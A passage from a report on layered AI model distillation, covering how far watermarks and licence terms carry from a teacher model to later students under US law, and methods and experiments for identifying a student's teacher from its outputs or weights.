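Visible habits should last longer. If a Gemma model asked follow-up questions at 88.9% of its teacher's rate, and its own student, C, asked them at 88.9% of the Gemma model's rate, C would ask them at about 79% of the original teacher's rate. For Qwen, the figure would be about 20%. These are also forecasts, and they assume that nobody filters out the questions between distillations.

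B's developers could also add their own watermark, as providers that serve the EU market now have to. B's watermark might then be clearly detectable in C even if A's had faded. One test could connect C to B and another B to A, if both key holders cooperated and C's developers had used B through its official service.

A group that already has watermarked student models could run a two-hop experiment without much difficulty. Chang and colleagues' students could each write new solutions with no added watermark, and fresh models could train on those. Testing the fresh models with the first teacher's key would replace the estimate with a measurement. A parallel chain that started with an unmarked teacher, tested with the same key, would show the false-positive rate.

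## Do terms of use and licences follow outputs into a new model?

A provider that detects its watermark in another company's model still needs a legal claim against that company. Most restrictions on outputs are promises in a contract, and a contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it. If model B is trained on model A's outputs and model C on B's, A's customers have agreed to A's terms, B's developers may have, and C's developers usually haven't. Some other areas of law can apply to people who never dealt with A's provider, but mainly if they knew, or should have known, that someone had obtained the outputs improperly.

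Licences on open models and datasets can travel with the files. In practice, developers further down the chain seldom pass on any demanding conditions.

### What the providers allow

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT and other services for individuals, users may not use outputs "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement with businesses has a similar ban, with two exceptions. Customers may train models that classify or organise data, provided they don't distribute or sell them, and they may use outputs to fine-tune OpenAI's own models. Neither contract defines "compete", so a start-up with a specialised tutoring model can't be sure whether its model counts as competing with OpenAI.

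Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits using outputs "to train an AI model" without prior authorisation, whether or not the model competes with Claude. This version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to the *Anthropic API Usage Policy* page on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* allows customers to use outputs to train sentiment-analysis tools and other models that don't compete with Anthropic's. But it also prohibits using outputs as "training targets" (the answers a model learns to reproduce), though that is the obvious way to train such a tool.

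Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) bar customers from using its services "to develop models that compete with the Services". The ban was still in place in 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*. Google's terms restrict the use of its services, while OpenAI's restrict the use of outputs. Someone who finds Gemini's replies in a public dataset hasn't necessarily used Google's services.

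All three companies generally let customers own the outputs, or at least don't claim them. OpenAI assigns its rights in them, "if any", to the user without conditions. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) makes the assignment "subject to your compliance", and ConductAtlas quotes a similar condition from Anthropic's commercial terms. A customer who distils Claude in breach of those terms may therefore never receive Anthropic's rights in the outputs, though this helps Anthropic only if it had any.

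Two of the companies also have terms that address customers who pass outputs on. Anthropic's commercial terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, forbid customers from supporting a third party's attempt to train a competing model. Google makes customers responsible for the use of generated content "by anyone you share it with". These clauses give the provider a stronger case against the first customer, but they don't create an agreement with whoever receives the outputs.

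Developers of open models take other approaches. DeepSeek lets anyone distil from R1 under the MIT License, which requires little more than keeping its notice on copies of the model. Meta's licence for Llama 2, released in 2023, prohibited using its outputs to improve any other large language model. Starting with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Meta allowed this on conditions. For example, anyone who releases a model trained on Llama's outputs, or fine-tuned from Llama itself, must put "Llama" at the start of the model's name.

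DeepSeek's student models built on Llama have names such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which don't seem to meet Meta's naming rule, although they make the connection to Llama obvious. If someone trained another model on replies from one of these models, it isn't clear that the rule would apply, because a DeepSeek model would have written those replies.

### One reply from A to C

Suppose the start-up in the earlier imagined chain trains B on A's solution to a programming problem, which it got through the reseller. B then solves a different problem, and the university group trains C on B's solution. The table roughly summarises the claims A's developer might have under US law. Courts have tested few of these claims in distillation cases.

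| A's possible claim | Reseller | Start-up that made B | University group that made C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Strongest claim | Only if it accepted A's terms | No |
| Copyright | Unlikely | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Trade secrets | Possible | Possible if it knew about deception | Very unlikely without such knowledge |
| Unauthorised computer access | Possible if it used false accounts | Possible if it took part | No |

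Whether the terms bind the start-up depends on how it got the replies. Anthropic applies its usage policy to anyone who submits inputs to its products, including people who reach Claude through authorised resellers. But describing someone as a user doesn't bind them to the terms. The start-up would have to accept them, for instance by clicking a button or using a site that displayed them clearly. If it bought a file of finished replies, it submitted no inputs, so even Anthropic's description doesn't cover it.

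The university group has no contract with A. OpenAI describes its terms as an agreement between "you and OpenAI", and nobody in the group ever entered into such an agreement. Hartford argues in the blog post *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses* that because OpenAI gives users ownership of outputs, users can publish them under a permissive licence, and others can then train competing models on the data without being bound by OpenAI's restrictions.

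That seems right about strangers who find the data, but not about the customer who publishes it. Owning outputs doesn't cancel a promise about how to use them, and a customer who publishes them so that others can build a competitor may well be breaking that promise.

Even a direct customer could argue that, once its contract ends, it is free to train a competing model on its old outputs. OpenAI's 2025 business agreement lists the clauses that continue after termination, and the ban on training competitors isn't among them. OpenAI could still pursue breaches from before the contract ended.

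The agreement generally caps each side's liability at a year's fees, but the cap doesn't apply to wilful misconduct, so a deliberate breach could cost more. Most disputes would go to private arbitration, so a breach might never lead to a public ruling that other companies could rely on.

### Can a provider enforce the ban?

The legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue that many restrictions in AI terms of use are legally fragile, as Jewitt and colleagues note in their study of permissive-washing. One of Henderson and Lemley's reasons is that model outputs and weights mostly lack copyright. A company that restricts their use by contract may be creating something like a private copyright, and federal copyright law can override such a contract. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, AI companies had suspended accounts for breaking these terms but hadn't sued for damages.

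Courts disagree about how far this argument goes. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed claims by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that collected and sold public posts. X's users owned the posts, and the judge held that X couldn't use its terms to control who copied them. An AI provider that has given its customers the rights to its outputs is in a similar position, though the outputs wouldn't exist without its paid service. But in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court in Chicago enforced a contract that restricted the use of a telephone directory, even though the listings had no copyright. OpenAI's consumer terms choose California law, so the Bright Data decision may be more relevant.

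### Is there any copyright in the reply?

Copyright would let A sue people it has no contract with, but A probably doesn't own any copyright in the reply. In March 2025 a US appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work must have a human author. The US Copyright Office had concluded two months earlier that writing a prompt doesn't normally make someone the author of the result. A Beijing court did protect an AI-generated image in 2023, but it treated the person who had written and adjusted the prompts as the author, so this approach would help A's customer and not A.

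The reply may contain someone else's work. In its *Service terms* (2026), OpenAI warns that code from its models may be subject to third-party licences. If A's model reproduced part of an open-source program, the programmer's rights would apply to anyone who copied that part, including the start-up. Those rights probably wouldn't apply to C, because B wrote a new solution to a different problem, and copyright doesn't protect a programming method.

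In the closest court case to layered distillation, human writers took the place of the intermediate model. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, refused to license its material to Ross Intelligence because Ross was building a competing research tool. Ross then bought about 25,000 memos from a contractor, LegalEase, whose lawyers wrote them using Westlaw's headnotes (short summaries of points of law). In February 2025 a federal judge ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and rejected its fair-use defence. Ross appealed.

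Neither the contractor's role nor the rewriting of the headnotes as questions and answers protected Ross in that ruling. But people had written the headnotes, and the judge could compare them with the memos one by one, which would be much harder with B's answers to new prompts. Fair use is also unpredictable. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same year, another judge accepted Meta's fair use defence for training on books, on the evidence in that case.

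Thomson Reuters also sued Ross for interfering with LegalEase's contract with Westlaw. A could try the same claim against the start-up if the start-up knew about A's terms and induced the reseller to break them. A couldn't use it against the university group, which knew nothing about A.

Copyright also allows an open licence to bind people who have never dealt with the owner. Anyone who copies a protected work needs the owner's permission, so they have to meet the licence's conditions. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that open-source conditions can be enforced through copyright. Whether copyright protects model weights is unsettled. Even if it does, C's developers copied B's replies and not its weights, so a licence on the weights would do little to bind them unless they had also accepted it as a contract.

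### Trade secrets, computer access and sanctions

Liability under trade-secret law depends more on what a company knew than on what it agreed to. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, a company can be liable for acquiring a secret if it knew or had reason to know that someone had obtained it by improper means. Those means include misrepresentation, so opening thousands of accounts under false names might qualify.

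A would still have to identify a secret. It sells its replies to the public, and the act treats reverse engineering as a lawful way to learn how a product works. A's best argument may come from *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a dispute about insurance quotes. Anyone could look up a single quote on a public website, but an appeals court held that using a bot to take millions of them could amount to misappropriating the secret database behind them. A could argue that a very large collection of replies reveals something about its model that no single reply does. A reasoning trace that A hides from customers would be a more obvious secret.

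In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that someone allowed to access a computer system doesn't break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act just by using it for a forbidden purpose. A paying customer who trains a competing model is therefore probably safe under that act, though someone who uses false accounts to get around a ban is at greater risk. C's developers never used A's computers, so computer-access law gives A no obvious claim against them.

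Governments can act without relying on the provider's contract. Under a US law enacted in January 2023, the president can sanction foreign companies that knowingly engage in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets. "Benefit from" might cover a company several distillation steps away from the original model. But the government would still have to treat distillation as trade secret theft.

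### A rule that would follow the chain

The copyright presumption that Mukherjee and Chang proposed in January 2026 adapts the "fruit of the poisonous tree" rule from American criminal law, which generally stops prosecutors from using evidence that the police found through an illegal search. Their version would work like this:

1. A court finds that a developer infringed copyright when it trained a model, and that fair use doesn't excuse it.
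2. A plaintiff offers initial evidence that a second model is "principally derived" from the first one's outputs or weights, or from those of a tainted successor.
3. The court presumes that the second model is tainted too, and its developer has to prove otherwise.
4. If the developer can't, the plaintiff can take action over commercial use of the model, even if none of its outputs resembles the plaintiff's work.

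Mukherjee and Chang propose a test of material dependence, under which a model can be "principally derived" from its teacher even if most of it comes from elsewhere. A court would consider how much of the training data came from the earlier model and how important that data was to the new model's abilities. Distilling from the earlier model, starting from its weights, or using its outputs for a "material portion" of the training data would count as derivation. Fine-tuning a lawfully trained model on a company's own licensed documents ordinarily wouldn't.

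The test doesn't set a percentage for material dependence, which matters for long chains. In the imagined chain, 30% of B's training texts came from A. If B's replies made up half of C's training texts, A's indirect share would be 15%. Under this test, a court would ask whether B depends materially on A and then whether C depends materially on B, rather than multiply the shares. If both answers are yes, C carries the full presumption, however little of A's influence remains.

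A developer could rebut the presumption with records of a clean lineage, such as digital fingerprints of every dataset, licences for the data, and a history of the model's saved versions. It could also retrain the model from scratch on clean data, or show through independent tests that it had removed the earlier model's influence. Mukherjee and Chang point to a similar rule in US patent law, which can require a manufacturer to prove that it didn't use a patented process. For developers who fail to rebut the presumption, they suggest remedies ranging from royalties to a temporary ban lasting as long as lawful development would have taken. Courts would order a model's destruction only in exceptional cases.

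Mukherjee and Chang expect critics to say that the rule would discourage innovation. They reply that it applies only after a court has found infringement, that developers can rebut it, and that keeping records should become cheaper. Large companies could afford the records more easily, but the current legal uncertainty may be even worse for small ones.

Critics may also object that the rule weakens fair use, because it depends on how developers made a model, not on what the model does. Mukherjee and Chang answer that fair use would still decide whether the first model infringed. But they accept that a valuable new purpose for C couldn't excuse the first model's infringement.

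Lemley had already warned that applying the poisonous-tree idea strictly across intellectual property could penalise useful products that don't infringe. He proposed that courts instead weigh the wrongdoer's state of mind, the chance of detecting the infringement, and how much the final product itself contributed. Mukherjee and Chang consider these factors unworkable for a chain of models. But leaving out state of mind means the university group would face the same presumption as a start-up that had deliberately hidden its source, although a court could reduce the damages for an innocent developer.

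The second step seems the weakest part of the proposal. The burden shifts only after the plaintiff has produced some evidence of derivation, and a developer that hides which teacher model it used also hides that evidence. The rule would work best where the distillation is already public or where other litigation has forced a company to disclose its records.

The rule also wouldn't protect A's terms of use. It would protect authors whose work A used, so it would never apply if A had trained its model lawfully, however openly B's developers broke A's terms. If A had infringed, its own later models could face the same presumption as B and C.

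Settlements might often prevent Mukherjee and Chang's rule from applying. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a judge held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Jewitt and colleagues report in their study of licence laundering that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion and that the settlement was approved in July 2026. Mukherjee and Chang would count unlawful sourcing as a reason to call a model tainted, but they require a court finding, which a settlement probably doesn't provide.

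### What happens to licences that people declare

Two audits by Jewitt and colleagues show how often licence information gets lost when developers openly list what they used. In both, the researchers started with the training datasets that model publishers declare on Hugging Face, then searched GitHub for applications that load those models.

In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt and colleagues traced 232,270 chains from dataset to application and sorted the licences into seven categories by the obligations they impose. Of the chains with a licensed model, 24.9% ended in an application that declared no licence. Some models also declared a licence although their training dataset had none, and 10% of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of these cases. For example, 243 models were trained on ImageNet-1K, a widely used image collection with no declared licence, and 208 of them declared one.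 Clarifying the rights to a few popular datasets could therefore resolve many of these cases.

The researchers then looked at the 87,639 chains in which the dataset, model and application all had a licence. Permissive terms reached the application 95.1% of the time. Terms in each category with stronger obligations did so less than 7% of the time. The figure was 4.7% for "share-alike" terms, which require derivatives to keep the same conditions.

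The results for AI-specific licences, such as Llama's, are the most relevant to terms on model use. Models kept this type of licence from their datasets in 55.8% of cases, but applications kept it from their models in only 4.2%. StarCoder, a code-writing model, has a licence that prohibits certain uses, and 314 of the 321 licensed applications built on it dropped that type of licence.

A changed licence label doesn't prove that anyone broke a licence. An application's licence may cover only its own code, while the model's terms still apply to the model. People also disagree about whether a model counts as a derivative of its training data. But the next developer may see only the application's label and not know that other terms apply.

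In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt and colleagues assembled 124,278 supply chains and checked whether models and datasets labelled with one of three common permissive licences included the full licence text and a copyright notice. Only 132 of 4,077 models (3.2%) had both. The researchers then checked whether notices were passed on from the models and datasets that had both, where they were most likely to survive. Applications kept the model's copyright notice in 121 of 2,104 links (5.75%), and models kept the dataset's notice in 16 of 58.

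The test counted a notice as kept only if its wording reappeared, ignoring differences in punctuation and capital letters, so it missed credit given in other words. Some of the applications may also have had no duty to include the notice. The MIT License requires it on copies of the software, and an application that downloads a model when it runs might not be distributing a copy. The 5.75% measures how often the notice reached the next user, and the rate of actual violations could be considerably lower than the remaining 94%.

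Neither audit can detect undeclared distillation, because the researchers could follow only the links that publishers had disclosed. Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets in the site's metadata. Each chain also includes just one step from training data to model, so the audits don't measure what happens to terms over two rounds of distillation.

A hidden teacher could even make a chain look more compliant. In the imagined case, the start-up's dataset, the university group's model and an application built on that model might all carry the MIT License. If the group declared the dataset, the first audit would count the licence as surviving the whole chain, although A had forbidden the training that made the chain possible.

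## Can an auditor identify the teacher without a watermark?

If a provider didn't watermark its text, or the mark has faded, an auditor has to look for the teacher's influence in the student's ordinary behaviour. In 2026 researchers showed that this can work when the student was trained directly on the teacher's output, provided the auditor has a short list of possible teachers that includes the right one. They haven't tested it on a second model trained on the student's output. The most similar experiments suggest that an auditor would usually find the last teacher in a chain and miss the first.

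### Why similar text isn't enough

Two models can write alike without either having learned from the other. They may have trained on the same web pages, or their developers may have wanted the same chatbot style. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, warn that shared training data could make unrelated models look related.

Some models have conspicuous writing habits. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.3 70B divided all 200 of its answers to a set of mathematics problems into steps with numbered headings, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "Let's solve this step by step" in a third of its answers. Either habit in another model would be a clue to its teacher, but public datasets can spread such habits to models whose developers never used Llama or Claude.

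A student can write quite differently from its teacher. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that distilled students from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families were at least about as easy to tell apart from their teachers as other models in the same family were from each other. So if an accused developer's model writes differently from the alleged teacher, that doesn't rule out distillation.

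The hardest problem is that many models already have ancestors in common. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) used an AI agent to trace the documented origins of four model releases. They found 1,060 dependencies, in chains of up to eight steps, including some that the models' developers did not know about. The count covers only what developers had disclosed. If a new model writes like DeepSeek-R1, it may have learned from R1, from one of R1's students, from a dataset that includes R1's replies, or from another model that also influenced R1.

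### Measuring what changed

Rawat and colleagues' method, published in July 2026, avoids some of these problems by comparing the student with a reference model. This is ideally the student's own starting checkpoint, or else an older or smaller member of its family. The auditor puts the same questions to every candidate teacher, then measures how well the student and the reference each predict the replies. For candidate $k$, with replies $y_i^{(k)}$ to questions $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the average score is:

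$$s_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ell_R(x_i, y_i^{(k)}) - \ell_S(x_i, y_i^{(k)})\right]$$

Here $\ell_S$ is the student's average loss per token on the reply and $\ell_R$ is the reference's. A high score means the student predicts this candidate's text much better than the reference does. The numbers below are invented.

| Text written by | Reference's loss | Student's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
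| Candidate X | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Candidate Y | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The student predicts Y's text better than X's, but so did the reference model, probably because Y's text is simple. The student's improvement over the reference is in predicting X's text, so X is the more likely teacher.

To test the method, Rawat and colleagues trained 24 students, one for each combination of four starting models, three teachers and two sets of mathematics questions. They kept the 19 that had improved at mathematics. For each student, the auditor had to pick the teacher from four candidates, which were the three teachers and a Gemma model that had not been used to train any student. Guessing would therefore be right for about five of the 19.

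| What the auditor compares | Teachers identified, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Length of replies | 7 |
| Shared phrases | 9 |
| Similarity of meaning | 8 |
| Student's ability to predict each candidate's text | 2 |
| The same ability relative to the reference | 19 |

Plain likelihood did worse than guessing because it favoured whichever candidate was easiest to predict. The reference-based score also worked when the auditor asked about programming instead of mathematics, a change that had made the watermark-basin test fail. In a separate trial with one small student, the method identified each of the three teachers from 32 training examples.

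These results come from favourable conditions. The reference was the student's exact starting model, which an outsider may not have. For a Llama student taught by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, an older instruction-following Llama model worked equally well as the reference, but the method picked the wrong teacher when the reference was a plain pretrained version of the student. The method also struggled when the teacher, Llama 3.3, had written its replies under highly customised instructions that the auditor didn't know. It then identified the teacher for two of four students, and for three after the auditor showed each candidate some of the student's answers.

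Rawat and colleagues then tested seven released models whose developers say they trained them on R1's replies, including DeepSeek's six official students. The method picked R1 from ten candidates for all seven models, but for none of them when the researchers removed R1's written reasoning and kept only its final answers. The method could still identify students of Llama 3.3, which writes no separate reasoning, so the auditor probably needs the same kind of text that the student learned from. That is a serious obstacle when the teacher is a closed model that shows customers only a summary of its reasoning.

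### QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues also examined three models whose teachers are not publicly known. The clearest result was for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Compared with its November 2024 preview, QwQ-32B had moved more towards R1 than towards any other candidate, on both sets of questions. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and Alibaba released QwQ-32B in March. These dates are consistent with QwQ-32B learning from R1 directly or through a public dataset of R1's replies.

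For R1, the highest-ranked candidates included OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview. A second test measured how much the score changed when plain codes replaced the unusual characters that o1 often uses. The change was 0.94 for R1, compared with 0.06 to 0.07 for four students that the researchers had trained on o1's text and at most 0.04 for models that probably hadn't learned from o1.

R1's figure is about 13 times that of models known to have learned from o1, which suggests that something else is inflating it. One cause may be the reference model, DeepSeek-MoE-16B, which is much smaller and older than R1. For GPT-OSS-120B, changing the reference cut the same measure from 0.83 to 0.32. Some of the influence could also come from the OpenAI text in R1's web data, without an organised campaign. OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distillation, helped to fund the study and employs one of the researchers.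 The research team calls these case studies preliminary.

The method can mislead when a candidate shares a teacher with the suspect model, as may have happened with GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS had no suitable older relative, so the researchers used GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019. R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest as possible teachers. If either were the teacher, OpenAI would have distilled a Chinese model, but Rawat and colleagues point out that both may have learned from o1, which is also a plausible teacher for GPT-OSS.

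### Working from text alone

An auditor who can see only a student model's replies can use SCOUT, which Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*. SCOUT replaces words with grammatical labels such as "verb" and "pronoun" and counts runs of three to five labels. It averages these counts into a profile for each candidate teacher and ignores the patterns that all candidates use about equally. It then measures the distance from the student's replies to each profile.

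Raw distances can mislead in the same way as plain likelihood, because some candidates write in a style close to everyone's. SCOUT therefore compares the student with the other candidates:

$$Z_k = \frac{D(S, T_k) - \bar{D}_k}{\sigma_k}$$

$D(S, T_k)$ is the student's average distance from candidate $k$, $\bar{D}_k$ is the other candidates' average distance from it, and $\sigma_k$ is the spread of those candidates' distances. Suppose the student is 0.30 from X, and the others average 0.50 with a spread of 0.10. X's score is $(0.30 - 0.50)/0.10 = -2$. If the student is 0.28 from Y, and the others average 0.32 with a spread of 0.08, Y's score is $(0.28 - 0.32)/0.08 = -0.5$. SCOUT chooses the candidate with the lowest score, so it would choose X even though Y is nearer. It abstains if the gap between the two lowest scores is too small.

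Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on 12 public models that other groups had made by further training two of R1's students. SCOUT identified R1 for all 12 on each of four question sets, and never for the two Qwen models that the R1 students started from. The reference-based method also identified R1 for all 12 on mathematics questions when it used those Qwen models as references. When it used the R1 students instead, it identified R1 for only three, because those references already contained R1's influence. On conversation questions, it identified R1 for none of the models on one set and four on the other, even with the Qwen references.

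R1's style evidently survived a good deal of later training. But for ten of the 12 models, that training was reinforcement learning or self-play without new replies from R1, and reinforcement learning had barely affected the watermark test either. The other two models were trained on more of R1's text.

In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) trace the origin of individual sentences in a distilled model's reasoning. They compare the probabilities that the teacher, the original student and the distilled model give each sentence. If the teacher gives a sentence a much higher probability than the original student does, they attribute it to the teacher. If the teacher and original student give it roughly the same probability but the distilled model gives it a different one, usually higher, they call the sentence "boosted". On average, over 70% of sentences fell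 into one of these two groups.

This analysis assumes that the auditor already knows the teacher. One of the models, LIMO-v2, had several teachers, so Liu and colleagues had to repeat the analysis with different ones. A boosted sentence is also weak evidence about any particular teacher, because the original student could have written it.

### When the true teacher isn't on the list

A test that always picks the highest-scoring candidate will pick one even if none of them is the teacher. Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, mainly used this multiple-choice form for image classifiers and generators, and noted that a threshold could turn it into a yes-or-no test. Rawat and colleagues set such a threshold on the margin between the top two candidates' scores. They name a teacher only if the margin is significantly above the threshold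 on each of two sets of questions and the same candidate scores highest on both.

The table shows the results for mathematics students when researchers removed the true teacher from the list. For the last column, they also set the threshold without any students of that teacher. The third row is the earlier method from *Who Taught You That?* (2025), which sorts replies by grammatical patterns and has no abstention rule of its own.

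| Method | Teacher present: correctly named | Teacher removed: wrong model named | Teacher removed and new to the threshold: wrong model named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference-based, original study | 13/19 | 0/19 | 5/19 |
| Reference-based, Jang and colleagues' rerun | 11/19 | 3/19 | 10/19 |
| *Who Taught You That?* | 14/19 | 11/19 | 11/19 |
| SCOUT | 18/19 | 0/19 | 0/19 |

The last column matters most because an auditor can seldom calibrate a test on known students of the model that turns out to be missing. In that column, the reference-based method named a wrong model for about a quarter of students in one study and half in the other. SCOUT named no wrong models, but with 19 students its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 18%. Its threshold also transferred imperfectly, with correct decisions falling from 74 to 58 out of 76 when each set of questions is counted separately.

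A provider that suspects one developer doesn't need the list. In *Poster*, a short conference paper, Chen and Du (2026) tested a single teacher and suspect by building two comparison groups. They trained 50 models on the teacher's reasoning and 50 on reference answers to the same questions, then measured how well each predicted the teacher's text. They calculated the p-value as in the watermark-basin test, but ranked the suspect against the 50 models trained on reference answers instead of ranking a real key against decoys. The lowest possible value was therefore 1/51, or about 0.02. Every distilled suspect reached it, and the test flagged no independent suspects. A single question provided very little evidence, but adding up the evidence from 500 questions separated the groups completely.

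The test assumes that the provider's logs contain questions the suspect trained on, and that the suspect's developers used the same training procedure as the auditor. The independent models used for comparison learned from reference answers, so the results don't show how often the test would wrongly flag a model that had learned from a different AI teacher with a similar style.

### What each test needs

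| Method | From the suspect | From the possible teacher | Also needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawat and colleagues | Token probabilities | Replies, with any reasoning the student learned from | Token probabilities from an earlier checkpoint |
| SCOUT | Text | Text | Text from other candidates |
| Liu and colleagues | Text and token probabilities | Token probabilities | Token probabilities from the original student |
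| Chen and Du | Predictions of the next token | Replies to questions in the suspect's training data | Many specially trained models |

Only SCOUT suits a suspect model whose provider sells its text output and reveals nothing else. SCOUT reads the first 2,000 characters of each reply, and in replies from R1's descendants, these are probably mostly reasoning. Its success with those models may therefore not carry over to a service that hides its reasoning.

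### Tests of weight lineage

Other tests check whether one model's weights were derived from another's, as they would be if a start-up downloaded a model, trained it a little further and claimed to have built it from scratch. A distilled student's weights needn't be derived from the teacher's, because the student can start from its own weights and learn only from the teacher's text.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes tests that use two models' weights to judge whether they were trained from separate random initializations. Across 210 pairs of open models, the tests identified every related pair. Their p-values are valid whatever data the models trained on, so two models with separate initializations count as independent even if one trained entirely on the other's outputs. A reliable weight test should therefore link DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B to Qwen, which supplied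 its initial weights, and not to R1, which supplied its training data.

Several methods test whether one model descends from another by comparing their weights. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) looks at how the spread of the attention weights varies from layer to layer, and *Who Built This Model?* (2026) uses the spectrum of the weight matrices. Nikolić and colleagues use only outputs, checking whether the suspect's next token matches the proposed parent's more often than it matches those of unrelated control models. On collections totalling over 600 models, 90% to 95% of the pairs they flagged were parent and child, and they found 80% to 90% of all such pairs.

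These tests could still help an auditor of distillation by identifying the model the suspect started from, which Rawat and colleagues' method needs as a reference. In a layered chain, a weight test could also show whether C's developers started from B's weights or only trained on B's replies.

### A, B or neither?

Suppose A taught B and B taught C, and an auditor applies the reference-based method to C. C learned to predict B's text, and B's text partly resembles A's. The auditor should therefore get a high score for B and a somewhat lower one for A. With invented scores and a threshold of 0.10 for the margin, the result depends on who is on the list:

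| Candidates | Highest score | Second | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and unrelated models | B, 0.40 | A, 0.33 | 0.07 | Neither |
| B and unrelated models | B, 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.32 | B |
| A and unrelated models | A, 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.25 | A |
| D (another student of A) and unrelated models | D, 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.22 | D |
| Unrelated models only | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.02 | Neither |

C is the same model in every row. When both sources, A and B, are on the list, the auditor gets no answer because the two are too alike. When B is missing, the auditor identifies A but can't tell whether A taught C directly. In the fourth row, the auditor accuses D, which had nothing to do with C.

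Jang and colleagues found this kind of confusion in seven real models trained on R1's replies when they added the other six to each model's list of candidate teachers. SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of all seven with the original lists, but of only one with the longer lists. The reference-based method, given the correct starting checkpoints, still identified R1 for six. R1 had taught all seven directly, so this was easier than finding a teacher two hops back. If C had learned from one of these students, even the reference-based method would probably identify the student rather than R1, because C trained on the student's text.

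In another experiment, they took 18 students of one teacher and trained copies of them on a second teacher's replies, making 36 cases. After this training, SCOUT identified the second teacher in all 36. In a separate set of 18 cases, they removed the second teacher from the list of candidates to see whether SCOUT would then identify the first. It did so in six, the number expected from guessing among the three remaining candidates. With the second teacher still on the list, the reference-based method identified it in 14 of those 18 cases.

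Both teachers in that experiment wrote text for the same student, so it wasn't a layered chain. In a chain, C never sees A's text, so A should be harder to find unless B copied A's style closely. Jang and colleagues stress that their failure to find the earlier teacher doesn't mean that nobody used it.

Rawat and colleagues say they didn't evaluate their method with several teachers or several stages of training. They also leave open whether it would point to "A, B, some mixture, or neither" if B rewrote A's replies before the student trained on them. Chen and Du have a little evidence on rewriting. Students trained on paraphrases of the teacher's reasoning showed weaker signs of the teacher, especially when another model wrote the paraphrases, but the test still flagged them all. The rewriting model wasn't a candidate, so this doesn't show whether a test that chooses from a list of models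 would pick the teacher or the rewriter. A paraphrase also stays much closer to A's text than B's answers to new questions would.

Some chains may be impossible to untangle from outputs, however good the method. Jang and colleagues prove that an auditor who sees only a model's replies and has to choose between two equally likely training histories can be right at most this often:

$$\frac{1 + \text{TV}}{2}$$

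The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the model's replies differ between the two histories, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. At a TV of 0.1, the best possible auditor would be right 55% of the time. If B would have written nearly the same replies without A's help, an auditor can't tell from C's replies whether A was involved.

An auditor may therefore do better to test one hop at a time. In the imagined chain, the start-up never released B but published 50,000 of its replies. If the dataset also includes the prompts, the auditor could put them to A's model and other candidates, then compare their answers with B's using SCOUT, which needs only text. The auditor could then use a separate test to compare C with the published replies. This approach works only if someone has already found the dataset and suspects that C learned from it.

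### An experiment that would settle it

Rawat and colleagues' 19 students could serve as intermediate models. Each would answer new questions, and fresh models from another family would train on the answers. To tell A's influence from B's, researchers would need four groups of final models:

1. A teaches B, and B teaches C.
2. B's starting model trains on human-written answers, with no help from A, and then teaches C.
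3. A different teacher takes A's place, and the rest of the chain stays the same.
4. A teaches C directly.

All four groups would use the same starting model for C and the same number of examples, and the second-hop questions would be new to B. Researchers would test every C with A and B on the list, with only A, with only B, with neither, and with another student of A in B's place. They would record how often each method selected A, selected B, selected the other student or abstained.

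The comparison between the first three groups matters most. If C resembles A more in the first group than in the second and third, A's influence has survived two rounds of distillation. If the resemblance is similar in all three, the methods can identify B at best. The fourth group would show whether an auditor can tell a direct student of A from an indirect one, which could matter a great deal to C's developers if they had never dealt with A.

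For Chen and Du's p-value to reach 0.01, researchers would need 99 control chains without A, each with two rounds of training. A university group could probably afford that with students of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters and about 1,000 examples per round, as in the July study. The controls should come from several model families and teachers, because 99 near-copies of one chain would be weak evidence of the false-positive rate for others. The researchers would also need a well-documented history of A, or they could mistake one of A's own teachers for A.

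## Which provenance controls could detect layered distillation?

An investigator tracing a chain one hop at a time needs evidence from different organisations. A's provider has logs of the queries it answered, and B's and C's developers know what they trained on.

Official advice concentrates on the first hop. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American AI companies do three things:

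1. Detect and act against suspicious prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour.
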